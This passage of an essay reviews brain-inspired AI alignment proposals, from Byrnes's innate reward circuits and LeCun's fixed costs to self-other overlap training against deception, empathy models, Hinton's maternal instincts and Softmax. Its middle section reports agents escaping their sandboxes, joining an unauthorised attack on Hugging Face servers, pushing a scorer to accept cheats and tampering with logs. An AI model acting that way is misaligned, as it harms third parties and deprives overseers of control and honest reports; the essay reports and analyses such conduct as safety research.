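Other experiments have linked particular circuits in the hypothalamus to loneliness and mating in mice. But the hypothalamus also produces aggression. In 2011, Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues stimulated neurons there and made male mice attack other mice and even an inflated glove. A designer who wants to copy the social drives therefore has to separate them from nearby drives such as aggression.

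### How an innate circuit can respond to a learned idea

Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist may feel ashamed. No gene can specify which neurons will represent "admired scientist", because those neurons acquire that meaning through experience, but the genes still have to produce shame at the right moment. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty of linking abstract symbols to the things they stand for.

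Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do:

1. The Learning Subsystem produces a thought, such as a memory or a plan.
2. The Steering Subsystem detects a few things through its own senses, without learning. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, responds to motion, faces and threats.
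3. When an innate response such as goosebumps occurs, the Thought Assessor for goosebumps strengthens its connections from neurons whose activity helped to predict it, and weakens the others.
4. With practice, the thought of a situation is enough to produce the prediction.
5. The Steering Subsystem combines such predictions with information about the body and sends back a reward or punishment, which changes what the animal does and learns.

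Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of these circuits. Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. Its innate trigger is roughly a few signs of mild danger without any sign of serious trouble, as when a baby is tickled or plays peekaboo. A Thought Assessor can then learn to predict laughter from more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke or an awkward silence.

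Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects. Some animals have brain circuits that resemble the proposed machinery. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of a learning centre. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, but these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate.

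### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

A rat experiment reported by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge in 2013 shows what such a mechanism could achieve. Byrnes has used it to explain how genes might install a goal. A lever appeared in the cage, followed by a squirt of extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats hated the water and learned to turn away from the lever. A different lever was followed by sugar water.

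Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats drugs that caused a severe salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, sniffing and nibbling it. They had not tasted the salty water again, so they could not have learned that they would now like it.

A learner that stored a single value for each lever could not have done this. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the taste of salt is worth −5 to a rat with enough salt and 5 to a rat that is short of it. A Thought Assessor that has fully learned the pattern predicts salt with a strength of 1 whenever the lever appears.

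| State of the rat | Stored value of the lever | Predicted salt × present value of salt |
|---|---|---|
| Enough salt | −5 | 1 × (−5) = −5 |
| Short of salt, before tasting it again | −5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

In Byrnes's account, the learned part of the brain only predicts that salt is coming. The innate part determines whether salt is currently good, and that can change without new learning. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic agent could behave the same way if it predicted how salt would affect its body. The experiment therefore supports the idea that brains compute rewards from predictions, but it doesn't favor Byrnes's circuit over Keramati and Gutkin's model.

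Safety engineers would like an AI system to behave well the first time it meets a new situation, as the rats did. But salt is an easy case because the tongue detects it directly, and there is no comparable sensor for honesty or another person's welfare. Byrnes argues in *I don't think that theory explains quite as much* that genes can make people want social status but not status alone, because the innate signal is too crude and also attaches to other things people have learned about. A designer who tried to make an AI care about people this way might likewise give it a motive that only overlaps with caring about people.

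### Hawkins's machine without the old brain

Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of the brain research company Numenta, argued in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that a machine that copied only the cortex would not have the urges to survive and reproduce, because those urges come from older parts of the brain. He argued that intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and compared the model to a map, which has no desires, although people can use it for good or bad purposes.

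Hawkins's argument is a good reply to the assumption that every intelligent machine will want to live. It doesn't cover a machine that acts, because acting requires goals and a model of the world doesn't provide them. Hawkins accepted that a useful machine would need goals and expected designers to supply them safely. Once a machine has goals, Omohundro's argument applies, since even a machine with no innate fear of death may still have to stay switched on to finish its task.

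Prediction can also serve as a goal. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, imagines a powerful predictor that takes over resources to ensure that it receives only easily predicted inputs. This is a thought experiment, but it shows that a machine built without a hypothalamus may still get a motive from its training objective.

Today's language models were first trained to predict text, and Hawkins might find such networks harmless. Their developers then trained them with rewards to make them useful, and deployed them as agents.

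### Zador and the attack on Hugging Face

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) that biological brains have a small set of wants that keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system, and that AI needs the same. He describes the helpful and harmless behaviour of language models as a veneer that comes from the last round of training and is easy to strip away.

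Zador's main example is an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly sealed in its own environment. They broke out and began to communicate with each other. Without being asked, roughly 700 of them joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack.

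One agent wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went back to work when another urged it to continue. A few agents walked away, and almost none tried to alert a human. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. The essay defines "know" and "care" in observable terms. A system knows an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and cares if the fact changes what it does.

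By the same definition, though, the agents cared a great deal about getting the scoring program to accept their cheats. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the program to accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs.

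This was specification gaming on a large scale. A narrow want, to get a good score, seems to have kept lasting control over a very capable system. Zador recommends this arrangement, but here the want was a bad one. The incident is good evidence that knowing a rule isn't enough to make an agent follow it. It is weaker evidence that the agents lacked wants, and it doesn't show that an innate want would have stopped them.

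If training can't easily remove built-in drives, developers would have to get them right before building them in, because mistaken drives would be just as hard to remove. Biological drives also don't fully control behavior. People on hunger strike, for example, override their hunger for weeks.

To test Zador's claim fairly, researchers could build protected drives into one of two copies of a model, then give both copies the same further training and the same tasks that reward bad behaviour. If the drives mattered, the copy with them would keep behaving well for longer.

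*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes joining a persistent drive to a general-purpose reasoner, much as Freud paired the id with the ego. Its experiments show that an adaptive drive can exist separately from reasoning and can arise without anyone giving the controller a task-specific goal. They did not test the combined system or the boundary that is supposed to keep it aligned. A drive that arises by itself is a mixed result for safety because the designer has not chosen its purpose.

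### LeCun's built-in costs

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes specifying an AI agent's basic drives by hand. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent with a learned model of the world and a cost module, which measures the agent's discomfort. Learning can't alter one part of that module, the intrinsic cost. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. The agent uses its world model to predict the results of different sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.

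LeCun's examples of intrinsic costs include penalties for pain and dangerous tools, and costs that fall when the agent has enough energy or perceives joy in people nearby. In later talks, he added guardrails, which are further costs that penalize harmful plans whatever task a user has set.

Suppose a robot carries a knife across a kitchen and tries to minimize the time in seconds plus 100 times the predicted chance of touching someone. The short route takes 10 seconds, and the long route takes 15 but has no risk of touching anyone.

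| What the world model predicts | Cost of the short way | Cost of the long way | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of contact on the short way | 10 + 20 = 30 | 15 | Long way |
| 1% chance of contact on the short way | 10 + 1 = 11 | 15 | Short way |

If the real chance is 20%, the second robot makes a dangerous choice even though its guardrail is intact, because the fixed cost relies on a learned prediction that is wrong. The guardrail also needs a way to recognise "someone" in a model whose internal concepts change as it learns, so LeCun's design has to solve the same symbol grounding problem as the brain.

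Planning against a fixed cost function has an advantage over training a chatbot to be harmless, because the agent must evaluate every plan against that function. But choosing the right costs is a separate problem. An agent that seeks signs of joy in people's faces has a motive to produce those signs by any means, as Loosemore's imagined nanny does with a dopamine drip. Byrnes replied to LeCun in 2023 that the architecture has an unsolved technical alignment problem, since nobody knows how to code costs that would reliably make such an agent kind.

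### Byrnes's empty slot

Byrnes agrees with Zador that a brain-like machine needs a steering system, but expects such a machine to be dangerous unless someone invents a new kind of reward function. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) imagines future developers who have a slot in their code labelled "reward function" and no idea what to put there. At first they can try something obvious, switch the machine off if it misbehaves, and try again, but this trial and error could fail catastrophically once the machine is capable enough.

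One obvious choice is to reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Byrnes calls such reward functions "behaviorist" and argues that they lead to scheming, because the machine can earn the same reward by misbehaving without getting caught. Ofria's self-copying programs did something similar by slowing down only during tests.

Human social drives may respond to thoughts as well as to outward events. A person can feel guilty about a plan that nobody else knows of, which Byrnes's theory attributes to Thought Assessors. A reward function that also responded to thoughts might discourage a harmful plan before the machine acted on it. But it would have to read the machine's thoughts accurately, and the machine would gain by learning to think about harmful plans in ways that the reward function missed.

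Byrnes has two broad ideas for designing the machine's reward system, but wrote at the end of 2025 that both have severe problems that may have no solution. One is to give the machine particular desires directly, such as wanting to obey the law. But as the machine keeps learning, it will form new concepts and encounter new options, and the desires may not apply to them as intended.

The other idea is to reverse-engineer human social instincts and build them, or something like them, into the machine. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that sufficiently human-like machines can probably bring about a good future if people can, and that if people can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

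The plan depends heavily on what "sufficiently human-like" means. Byrnes's biggest worry about the plan in 2025 was that social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society where no one is too powerful. Those conditions would have to hold for as long as the machine was running, and Byrnes doubts that this is feasible. The worry is consistent with the public goods experiments, in which people's contributions held up much better when others could punish them.

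The instincts can also lead to both good and bad behaviour. Byrnes connects the drive called Sympathy Reward with both compassion and dehumanisation, and Approval Reward with both enforcing norms and seeking status. A machine with an accurate copy of these drives would have the capacity for all four behaviours.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that research towards whole brain emulation, which would reproduce a particular person's brain in software, might first produce neuromorphic AI built from brain mechanisms that its builders only half understood. A faithful emulation might at least keep the person's motives, but this neuromorphic AI could lack human motives and also be harder to analyse than a machine that people had designed from the start.

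This warning applies strongly to Byrnes's subject, because researchers may understand one of the two subsystems before the other. If they work out the cortex's learning method before they understand social instincts, they will be able to build a powerful learner with an arbitrary reward function. Research on the steering circuits alone carries less of this risk.

### Plans to read the reward function from the brain

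Mineault and colleagues hoped to make progress on both theory and measurement. Their 2024 roadmap assesses seven ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer:

- build models of the senses that are as robust as the real ones, and find out how they work
- simulate animals' brains and bodies together in virtual worlds
- simulate brains in biophysical detail, from maps of their wiring and recordings of their activity
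- scale up existing models of human reasoning into better cognitive architectures
- fine-tune AI systems on brain data
- infer the brain's loss functions, the signals that its learning tries to reduce, along with its rewards
- use methods from neuroscience to interpret artificial networks

The roadmap moves from concrete engineering towards more conceptual ideas. Its sixth proposal is to infer the brain's loss and reward functions by combining several methods. Researchers can train artificial networks on different objectives and see which one produces activity most like the brain's. They can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. They can also compare related species, such as two with different social habits, to find corresponding differences in their steering circuits.

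Each method can produce a wrong answer that fits the data. Someone who returns a lost wallet may care about the owner, want praise or fear being seen to keep it, and a reward function based on any of these motives would explain the act. The motives would lead to different behaviour only in other circumstances, such as on an empty street. Similarity to brain activity is also an uncertain guide, as the V1 front ends showed, because the feature that makes a network resemble the brain may not be the one that makes it safe. Comparing species helps because it can link a difference in behaviour to a difference in a particular circuit.

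Mineault and colleagues name shortages of data and tools as a main bottleneck. They estimate that the capacity to record neurons doubles every 5.2 years with electrical methods and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, over five years, electrical recording capacity would roughly double and imaging capacity would grow about ninefold, while AI computing power would grow 64- to 1,024-fold. They also want better theories of when a brain-like design improves safety, and closer contact between researchers who rarely read work from one another's fields.

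One objection to copying the brain wholesale is that it would reproduce human faults too. The objection is sensible, but copying selectively requires a designer to know which parts of the reward system can safely be left out. Fear of disapproval, for example, might look like a weakness but turn out to support honesty.

### Kiefer's objection

Kiefer argues that installing the brain's cost functions in a machine would be "precisely half the story" of deep alignment. A deeply aligned machine would have motives of its own and really value something, beyond behaving as though it did. In this view, reward functions are only constraints on a living system. The activity they constrain comes from the system's own physical fluctuations, which life tends to make as varied as the constraints allow.

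Empowerment, which Christov-Moore and colleagues want vulnerable machines to seek, illustrates the combination. In Kiefer's notation it is the largest possible value of

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about which state will follow, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If an agent has four equally likely actions and each leads to a different state, H(S) is 2 bits and H(S|A) is zero, so the total is 2 bits. If the four states follow at random whatever the agent does, H(S|A) is also 2 bits and the total is zero. The measure therefore rewards variety that the agent controls.

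An ordinary computer can calculate this formula, but Kiefer says that calculating it isn't enough for genuine motivation. A digital chip suppresses small physical fluctuations so that its code runs exactly, whereas a living body uses them to produce action. Genuine motivation would need hardware whose physics directly carries out the thinking. A mind on such hardware could not be copied to another machine and would die with its body.

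Kiefer expects systems without such motivation to game their specifications, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess avoids looking at messy rooms. But a mortal body doesn't seem to prevent the problem, because living things do this too. Animals like saccharin, for example, and people take drugs that act on the brain's reward system.

Kiefer also thought that today's kind of AI was unlikely to become a successful schemer because it lacked life-like motivation. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this, since digital agents coordinated a deception for days. Whether they truly valued anything makes no difference to the company whose servers they attacked. Kiefer's argument may be more relevant to whether a machine could be a moral agent than to whether it would do harm.

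### What researchers have tested

The best-known experiments from Hawkins's and LeCun's groups concern the learning part of their proposals. In 2025, Hawkins's colleagues tested Monty, a system that learns the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them, on 77 household items. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, learned from over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. It then planned how a robot arm could pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories.

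V-JEPA 2 received its goals as pictures of the desired result and chose actions that it predicted would make the scene more like those pictures. This supports LeCun's claim that an agent can plan with a learned world model. The experiments did not test fixed costs for harm or a guardrail that conflicted with the task. Similarly, tests of whether a cortex-like machine can recognise a cup by touch do not show whether it would stay harmless once it had goals.

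Yoshida and Man's simulation comes closer to testing social drives, because its agents learned to feed a partner only when the partner's needs were part of their own drive. But the researchers could write the partner's energy level directly into the reward. Byrnes's proposal has to work for a machine that must learn what people are and what they need, and the experiment did not include that learning.

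In 2025, Byrnes wrote that alignment is harder to study than neuroscience partly because evidence is lacking, since brain-like AGI does not exist yet. In *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026), Byrnes still holds that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. Because no machine of this kind exists yet, the claim that copying the brain's innate reward system would make one safer remains untested.

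The proposal's relevance also depends on which kind of AI people build. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that language models would stop improving before they reached AGI, though he acknowledged that they were still improving. They have continued to improve since. Marblestone accepts that if large language models can reach general intelligence without continuous learning or a separate world model, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

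## Building in empathy and care

Byrnes's plan is for future machines, but other researchers want to build empathy into current language models or simple simulated agents. The software company AE Studio has tested its method on language models. The company's *Self-Other Overlap* introduced the method in July 2024 to address the familiar worry that a model may behave well throughout training and then act against people once it is deployed or has gained enough power.

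### How self-other overlap training works

Self-other overlap is how similar a model's internal activity is when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about someone else in a similar situation. AE Studio tries to train models to have the kind of overlap that Soares thought might explain human empathy. The reasoning is that a model has no motive to mislead itself, so it should stop misleading anyone it represents in the same way.

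Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, base their proposal on brain research. Mirror neurons are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more self-other overlap than usual in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain, and are more likely to deceive and manipulate. These are correlations, as with similarity to V1 and robustness, so the overlap may accompany kindness without causing it.

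The training works as follows:

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model has the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob.
2. The model processes both prompts, and the researchers record its activity at one chosen layer.
3. They calculate the average squared difference between the two recordings, which is the loss that training tries to reduce.
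4. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to bring the recordings closer together.

With n recorded values, the loss is

L = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where aᵢ comes from the prompt about the model itself and bᵢ from the prompt about Bob. Take an invented case with three values. If the model's activity is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for itself and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for Bob, the loss is (0.36 + 0 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.17. If training moves Bob's values to (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), the loss falls to about 0.02. The formula contains nothing about honesty. It is also symmetrical, so training could reduce the loss by making the model treat itself more like Bob.

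### The burglar test

In the test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item and another contains an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. Bob and the model both want to steal the expensive item. Bob asks where it is, and the model has to recommend a room. Carauleanu and colleagues counted recommending the room with the cheap item as deceptive.

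The researchers trained three language models five times each, which took about 65 minutes in total on one graphics processor. They tested every trained version on 250 examples whose items and rooms had not appeared in training. To check general ability, they used MT-Bench, a set of questions scored out of 10.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After training | MT-Bench before and after |
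|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

Deception fell steeply, but the two larger models lost about 5% of their MT-Bench scores. The high starting rates are less alarming because a deceptive answer may only mean that the model followed the role it was given. The prompt describes the model as wanting to steal the item and keep it from others.

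Blurring the distinction between self and other could make a model useless at tasks that depend on it. For example, a doctor who can take penicillin should not prescribe it to an allergic patient. To test for this problem, Carauleanu and colleagues gave the models another puzzle, in which the model and Bob have seen the same kind of object in different rooms and the model has to identify where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time.

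### Honesty or a learned habit

The training prompts use almost the same words as the test. A thief would go to the room with the valuable item, so a model that learns to treat Bob's prompt like its own will tend to name that room to Bob. It could learn this response without becoming more honest in other situations.

Carauleanu and colleagues tested how well the effect generalized to nine other scenarios. Seven changed the burglar's name, the wording of the goal or question, or some combination of these. The other two were new stories about a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training.

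| Scenario | Mistral | Gemma | CalmeRys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rewordings, average | 56.7 → 12.4 | 98.4 → 9.9 | 100 → 0.8 |
| Escape room | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |
| Treasure hunt | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |

The results for the larger models are impressive, since nobody had trained them on the new stories. However, the honest answer in all nine scenarios is the room with the valuable object, so a model that had only learned to name that room would get a perfect score. The puzzle about Bob's beliefs doesn't rule this out, because both of its rooms contain the valuable object. A better test would include cases where the honest answer is the room with the plastic fork.

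Mistral's transfer to new stories was also inconsistent. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Carauleanu and colleagues trained it to make the same next-word predictions for both prompts, instead of matching its activity at an inner layer. Deception in the burglar test fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, much as it did in the later version. But this time deception also fell in the treasure hunt, from 98.4% to 57.8%, while it hardly changed in the escape room, from 100% to 94.6%.

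Two of Mistral's published answers make the habit explanation more plausible. After training, it sent Bob to the dining room, where the espresso machine was, but added, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others," although nobody had mentioned a decoy. In another answer, it gave Bob the right room for a gaming computer but reasoned that the computer was "likely" to be where people used it most, although the prompt had stated where it was. Both answers help Bob, but they don't read as if the model had learned to be honest with him.

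The measured overlap is only loosely related to the drop in deception. Gemma's deception fell by about 90 percentage points, while the overlap measure that Carauleanu and colleagues had used for Mistral did not change. They then looked at a different set of layers and found more overlap there.

Carauleanu and colleagues did not include a matched control. They compared their method with the untrained model and with an instruction to be honest, but a plain instruction is a weak comparison for training. They could have trained a copy of each model directly to name the right room, using the same number of examples. They could also have applied the same loss to pairs of prompts about Bob and Alice, which don't refer to the model itself. If either copy had done as well as their method in the new stories, the empathy idea would have added nothing.

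*Artificial Empathy* (2026), which proposes another way to build empathy into agents, calls the overlap method "primarily intuition-driven" and objects that it depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others. Prompts containing "you" and "Bob" may not locate those representations. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and want to test the method on models trained to hide their intentions for long periods. The claim that overlap makes AI honest has been only partly tested, and all the results so far come from AE Studio's own team and from models far behind the leading ones of late 2026.

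### An agent that stops noticing others

Carauleanu and colleagues also trained small networks to control two agents in a simulated space with a real goal and a fake one. Only the blue agent could tell which was which, so the red agent followed the blue one and got trapped if it reached the fake goal. In the deceptive version, the blue agent earned a reward when the red agent was near the fake goal, and learned to lead it there before heading for the real one.

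The researchers then added a loss that compared the blue agent's internal activity when the red agent was out of sight (the "self" situation) with its activity when the red agent was in view (the "other" situation). Another term kept the blue agent's movements close to its old ones, to preserve its abilities. After 10,000 more episodes, the blue agent behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, although it could still earn the reward for trapping its follower.

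Empathy may not explain the blue agent's honest behaviour. If the blue agent's internal activity is the same whether or not the red agent is in view, it can't react to the red agent at all. That would stop it from leading the red agent into a trap, but also from waiting for it or guiding it to safety. An easy control would be to hide the red agent's position from the blue agent, which might produce the same honest behaviour.

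The same explanation fits the finding that average overlap distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones with 94% accuracy after a few hundred episodes and 100% after more. The honest agent's reward did not depend on the red agent, so the honest agent had no reason to pay attention to it. An agent rewarded for rescuing the red agent would have to watch it closely, and this measure might classify the rescuer as a deceiver.

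### Whether overlap leads to caring

Some researchers expect empathy to arise without special training. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that a brain learns to predict rewards from its internal picture of a situation. The pictures for "I am being hugged" and "someone else is being hugged" are similar, so the good feeling attached to one should carry over to the other.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes calls the argument that empathy arises by default obviously flawed, and he thinks Carauleanu has made claims similar to that argument. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu. Eating tofu produces a taste and a feeling of fullness that watching a friend eat it does not, so the brain has every opportunity to learn the difference.

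Suppose a baby expects a reward of 0.5 from seeing someone else hugged, and each hug it watches without feeling anything halves this expectation. After ten such hugs, the expectation is about 0.0005. Byrnes accepts that some empathy of this kind may appear briefly in early childhood, but thinks learning removes it almost at once unless the brain has a specific mechanism to protect it. Millidge's reply hinted at such a mechanism, but Byrnes found the reply a bit vague.

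AE Studio's method trains the overlap directly, so Byrnes's argument doesn't refute it. The argument does suggest that the effect may not last. If a model is later rewarded for treating Bob differently from itself, it can learn to tell the two apart again. The experiment with the blue agent did not settle this, because the overlap loss was applied for as long as the deceptive reward was. Researchers could check by stopping the overlap training and continuing with the reward alone.

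Byrnes also distinguishes imagining another person's feelings from wanting that person to be well. A torturer may be very good at imagining what a victim feels. In a milder example, one commenter on Byrnes's essay describes making a sudden comeback in a strategy game, picturing the opponent's dismay, and chuckling. Picturing that dismay more accurately would not make the victory less enjoyable.

### Agents that respond to another's pain

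Feng, Zeng and Lu, from Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built a spiking network that models affective empathy, the capacity to feel what another feels, and applied it to what they call an altruistic rescue task. The network first learns to connect an agent's own pain with the outward signs of pain. When the agent sees those signs in a companion, some of the same neurons fire, which prompts it to help. Unlike overlap training, the design also has neurons that distinguish the agent's own state from its companion's.

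A later model by Zhao, Feng and colleagues rewards the agent for relieving another's distress, and the agent weighs this reward against its own task. Altruism here means putting helping ahead of the task. The researchers could raise or lower the agent's empathy with inhibitory neurons, and agents with more empathy chose to help more often. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) cites both models and adds theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want.

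This mechanism has been tested experimentally, and the adjustable empathy works as a kind of control. It resembles the shared drive in Yoshida and Man's simulation, except that the agent learns to recognize distress from its own experience. But the designers chose the signs of distress and made relieving distress rewarding. People also hide pain, fake it, and need help with things that don't hurt, so the safety claim has been tested only in part.

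### Empathy's favourites

Even a perfect copy of human empathy might be a poor safeguard. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* that "if you want to be good and do good, empathy is a poor guide". In a philosophical article with the same title, Prinz argues that moral judgement doesn't need empathy but involves emotions such as anger and disgust, and that empathy is prone to biases that can make it harmful. Prinz thinks concern for others does somewhat better than empathy but is also of limited use.

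In the burglar test, a model that treats Bob as itself helps him steal an espresso machine from someone who never appears in the prompt. Honesty towards the person asking can harm someone who isn't there, and a decision that an AI discusses with only one person may affect millions.

Defenders of empathy reply that its biases are not fixed. *How the case against empathy overreaches* (2023) argues that critics draw an unwarranted conclusion from evidence about how people's empathy happens to work. In an essay summarised in *Does empathy have limits*, the psychologists Daryl Cameron, Michael Inzlicht and William Cunningham argue that empathy's apparent limits reflect choices people make when they balance competing goals.

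People can choose to care more widely, which is encouraging. But if other goals determine how far empathy extends, a designer would need to do more than build it in, because a machine with a strong reason to ignore someone's suffering may do so. The designer could give everyone equal weight in the machine's choices, which evolution did not do. The safety would then come from that rule, and the designer would need to show that empathy adds something to it.

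*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) treats empathy as a critical ingredient of morality. It argues that building ethics from the inside out may work better than prescribing how a machine should learn to behave. It compares the brains of psychopaths with average brains to find the regions involved. This comparison could show what is missing when empathy fails, but not how to keep a machine with working empathy from favouring some people over others.

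### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants machines that favour people. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called for AI with "maternal instincts" to counter its tendency to seek more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports his argument that nobody will be able to keep superintelligent machines permanently subservient. His example of a less intelligent being guiding a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother.

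Hinton repeated the idea at a conference in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him as wanting AIs to "care more about us than they do about themselves". Self-other overlap could not provide this, because a machine that represented people exactly as it represented itself would value them only as much as it valued itself, which might be very little.

An obvious objection is that a mother does not obey her child. She takes away the scissors, sets bedtime and holds the child still for an injection. A machine that cared for people in this way might overrule them whenever it thought it knew better, and people, unlike children, would never outgrow its care and take charge of their own lives. Hinton can answer that he has already given up on obedience, and that if machines are going to be more powerful than people regardless, it is better that they care.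 The answer is reasonable if he is right that people cannot keep control, but it leaves them with no way to correct a machine whose idea of their welfare is mistaken.

Babies influence their mothers largely by crying, which mothers find hard to bear. A machine built to respond to human distress in the same way could end the distress by solving the person's problem or by sedating the person. Mothers rarely sedate their babies because they have many other motives and live among people who would stop them. A designer would have to supply substitutes for both.

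Maternal care is also among the most selective kinds of care. Many mammals feed their own young and attack strangers that come near them. Hinton wants a machine to regard all of humanity as its child, which no mother does. If each company built a machine devoted to its own customers, the machines might fight one another on those customers' behalf.

Hinton has named a goal without describing a mechanism for achieving it, so his claim has never been tested. Yoshida and Man's helpful agents are a small step in this direction, but they could not overrule their partner or misunderstand what was good for it.

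### Softmax and the cooperation of cells

Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, uses the body as his model instead of the family. *Align to flourish* sets out the programme of Softmax, the company he founded. Liver cells and muscle cells do very different things but share the goal of keeping the organism healthy. Softmax calls this organic alignment, in which individuals who depend on one another take on the flourishing of the group as a common goal.

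Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Hierarchical alignment works until the person or the rules are wrong, and Softmax argues that this becomes more likely as the AI becomes smarter. An organically aligned agent should get better at aligning itself as it becomes more intelligent.

The biology comes partly from Michael Levin, whom *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* names among the company's collaborators. In *Anatomical decision-making by cellular collectives*, Levin describes how cells of all kinds, not only neurons, communicate through electrical networks. Together, they can solve problems that no single cell could, such as building the right body part in the right place.

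Softmax plans to reproduce this in stages:

1. Agents learn to align with one another in small groups, in simple worlds that resemble games.
2. Each successful group acts as a larger and more capable agent.
3. The larger agents form groups in turn, and the cycle repeats.
4. Eventually the agents become capable enough to enter into organic alignment with people.

Cells have a genetic reason to cooperate that these agents lack. Almost all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, so Hamilton's rule favours sacrifice among them, as it did among closely related robots. Softmax can point out that people form families, companies and nations without being genetically identical. But human groups often depend on punishment, as the public goods experiments showed.

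Bodies also use enforcement to keep their cells aligned. In an exchange recorded in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, Shear told a questioner that failures of organic alignment look like cancer, while failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. He added that every agent has to align itself constantly, and that any step can go wrong. He also accepted that it is not enough for cells to generally try to stay aligned. The immune system, for example, kills many cells that have begun to turn cancerous. An AI society would need an equivalent that could recognise and stop a defector more intelligent than its neighbours.

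A healthy body also discards many of its own cells. It sheds skin every day, and an embryo's fingers separate because the cells between them die. If people became cells in a larger whole, the whole could flourish even if they did not. A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* similarly fears that organically aligned AIs might come to see humans as parasites instead of useful members. The commenter also objects that the way people align with one another has produced dictators such as Stalin and Mao, and reports finding nothing from Softmax that addressed either risk.

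*Align to flourish* describes a research programme with simulations under way, but gives no results. Success in the first stage would show that agents can learn to cooperate with agents like themselves. The programme includes people only in the last stage, so the claim that organic alignment would make AI safe for people has never been tested. Softmax could test part of this claim much earlier by adding a weaker agent that contributes nothing to the group and measuring how the others treat it.

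## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the eight proposals has passed a fair test of its main safety claim. The two about adversarial examples failed, and the evidence on the other six is partial or missing.

| Case | Safety claim | Who tested it, and how | Result | Did the biological feature do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby's homeostat | A machine that searches for new settings recovers from faulty wiring | Ashby, with and without the search | Tested only in part | Yes, in a device with four magnets |
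| Evolved cooperation | Selection can produce agents that treat others well | Floreano, Waibel and colleagues, by varying relatedness and selection among simulated robots | Tested only in part | Yes, among the robots themselves |
| Designed motives | Human-like drives, moral emotions or weak constraints keep a machine benign | Nobody, though developers ran some of the drives | Psi's drives tested only in part; Waser's and Loosemore's designs never tested | Unknown |
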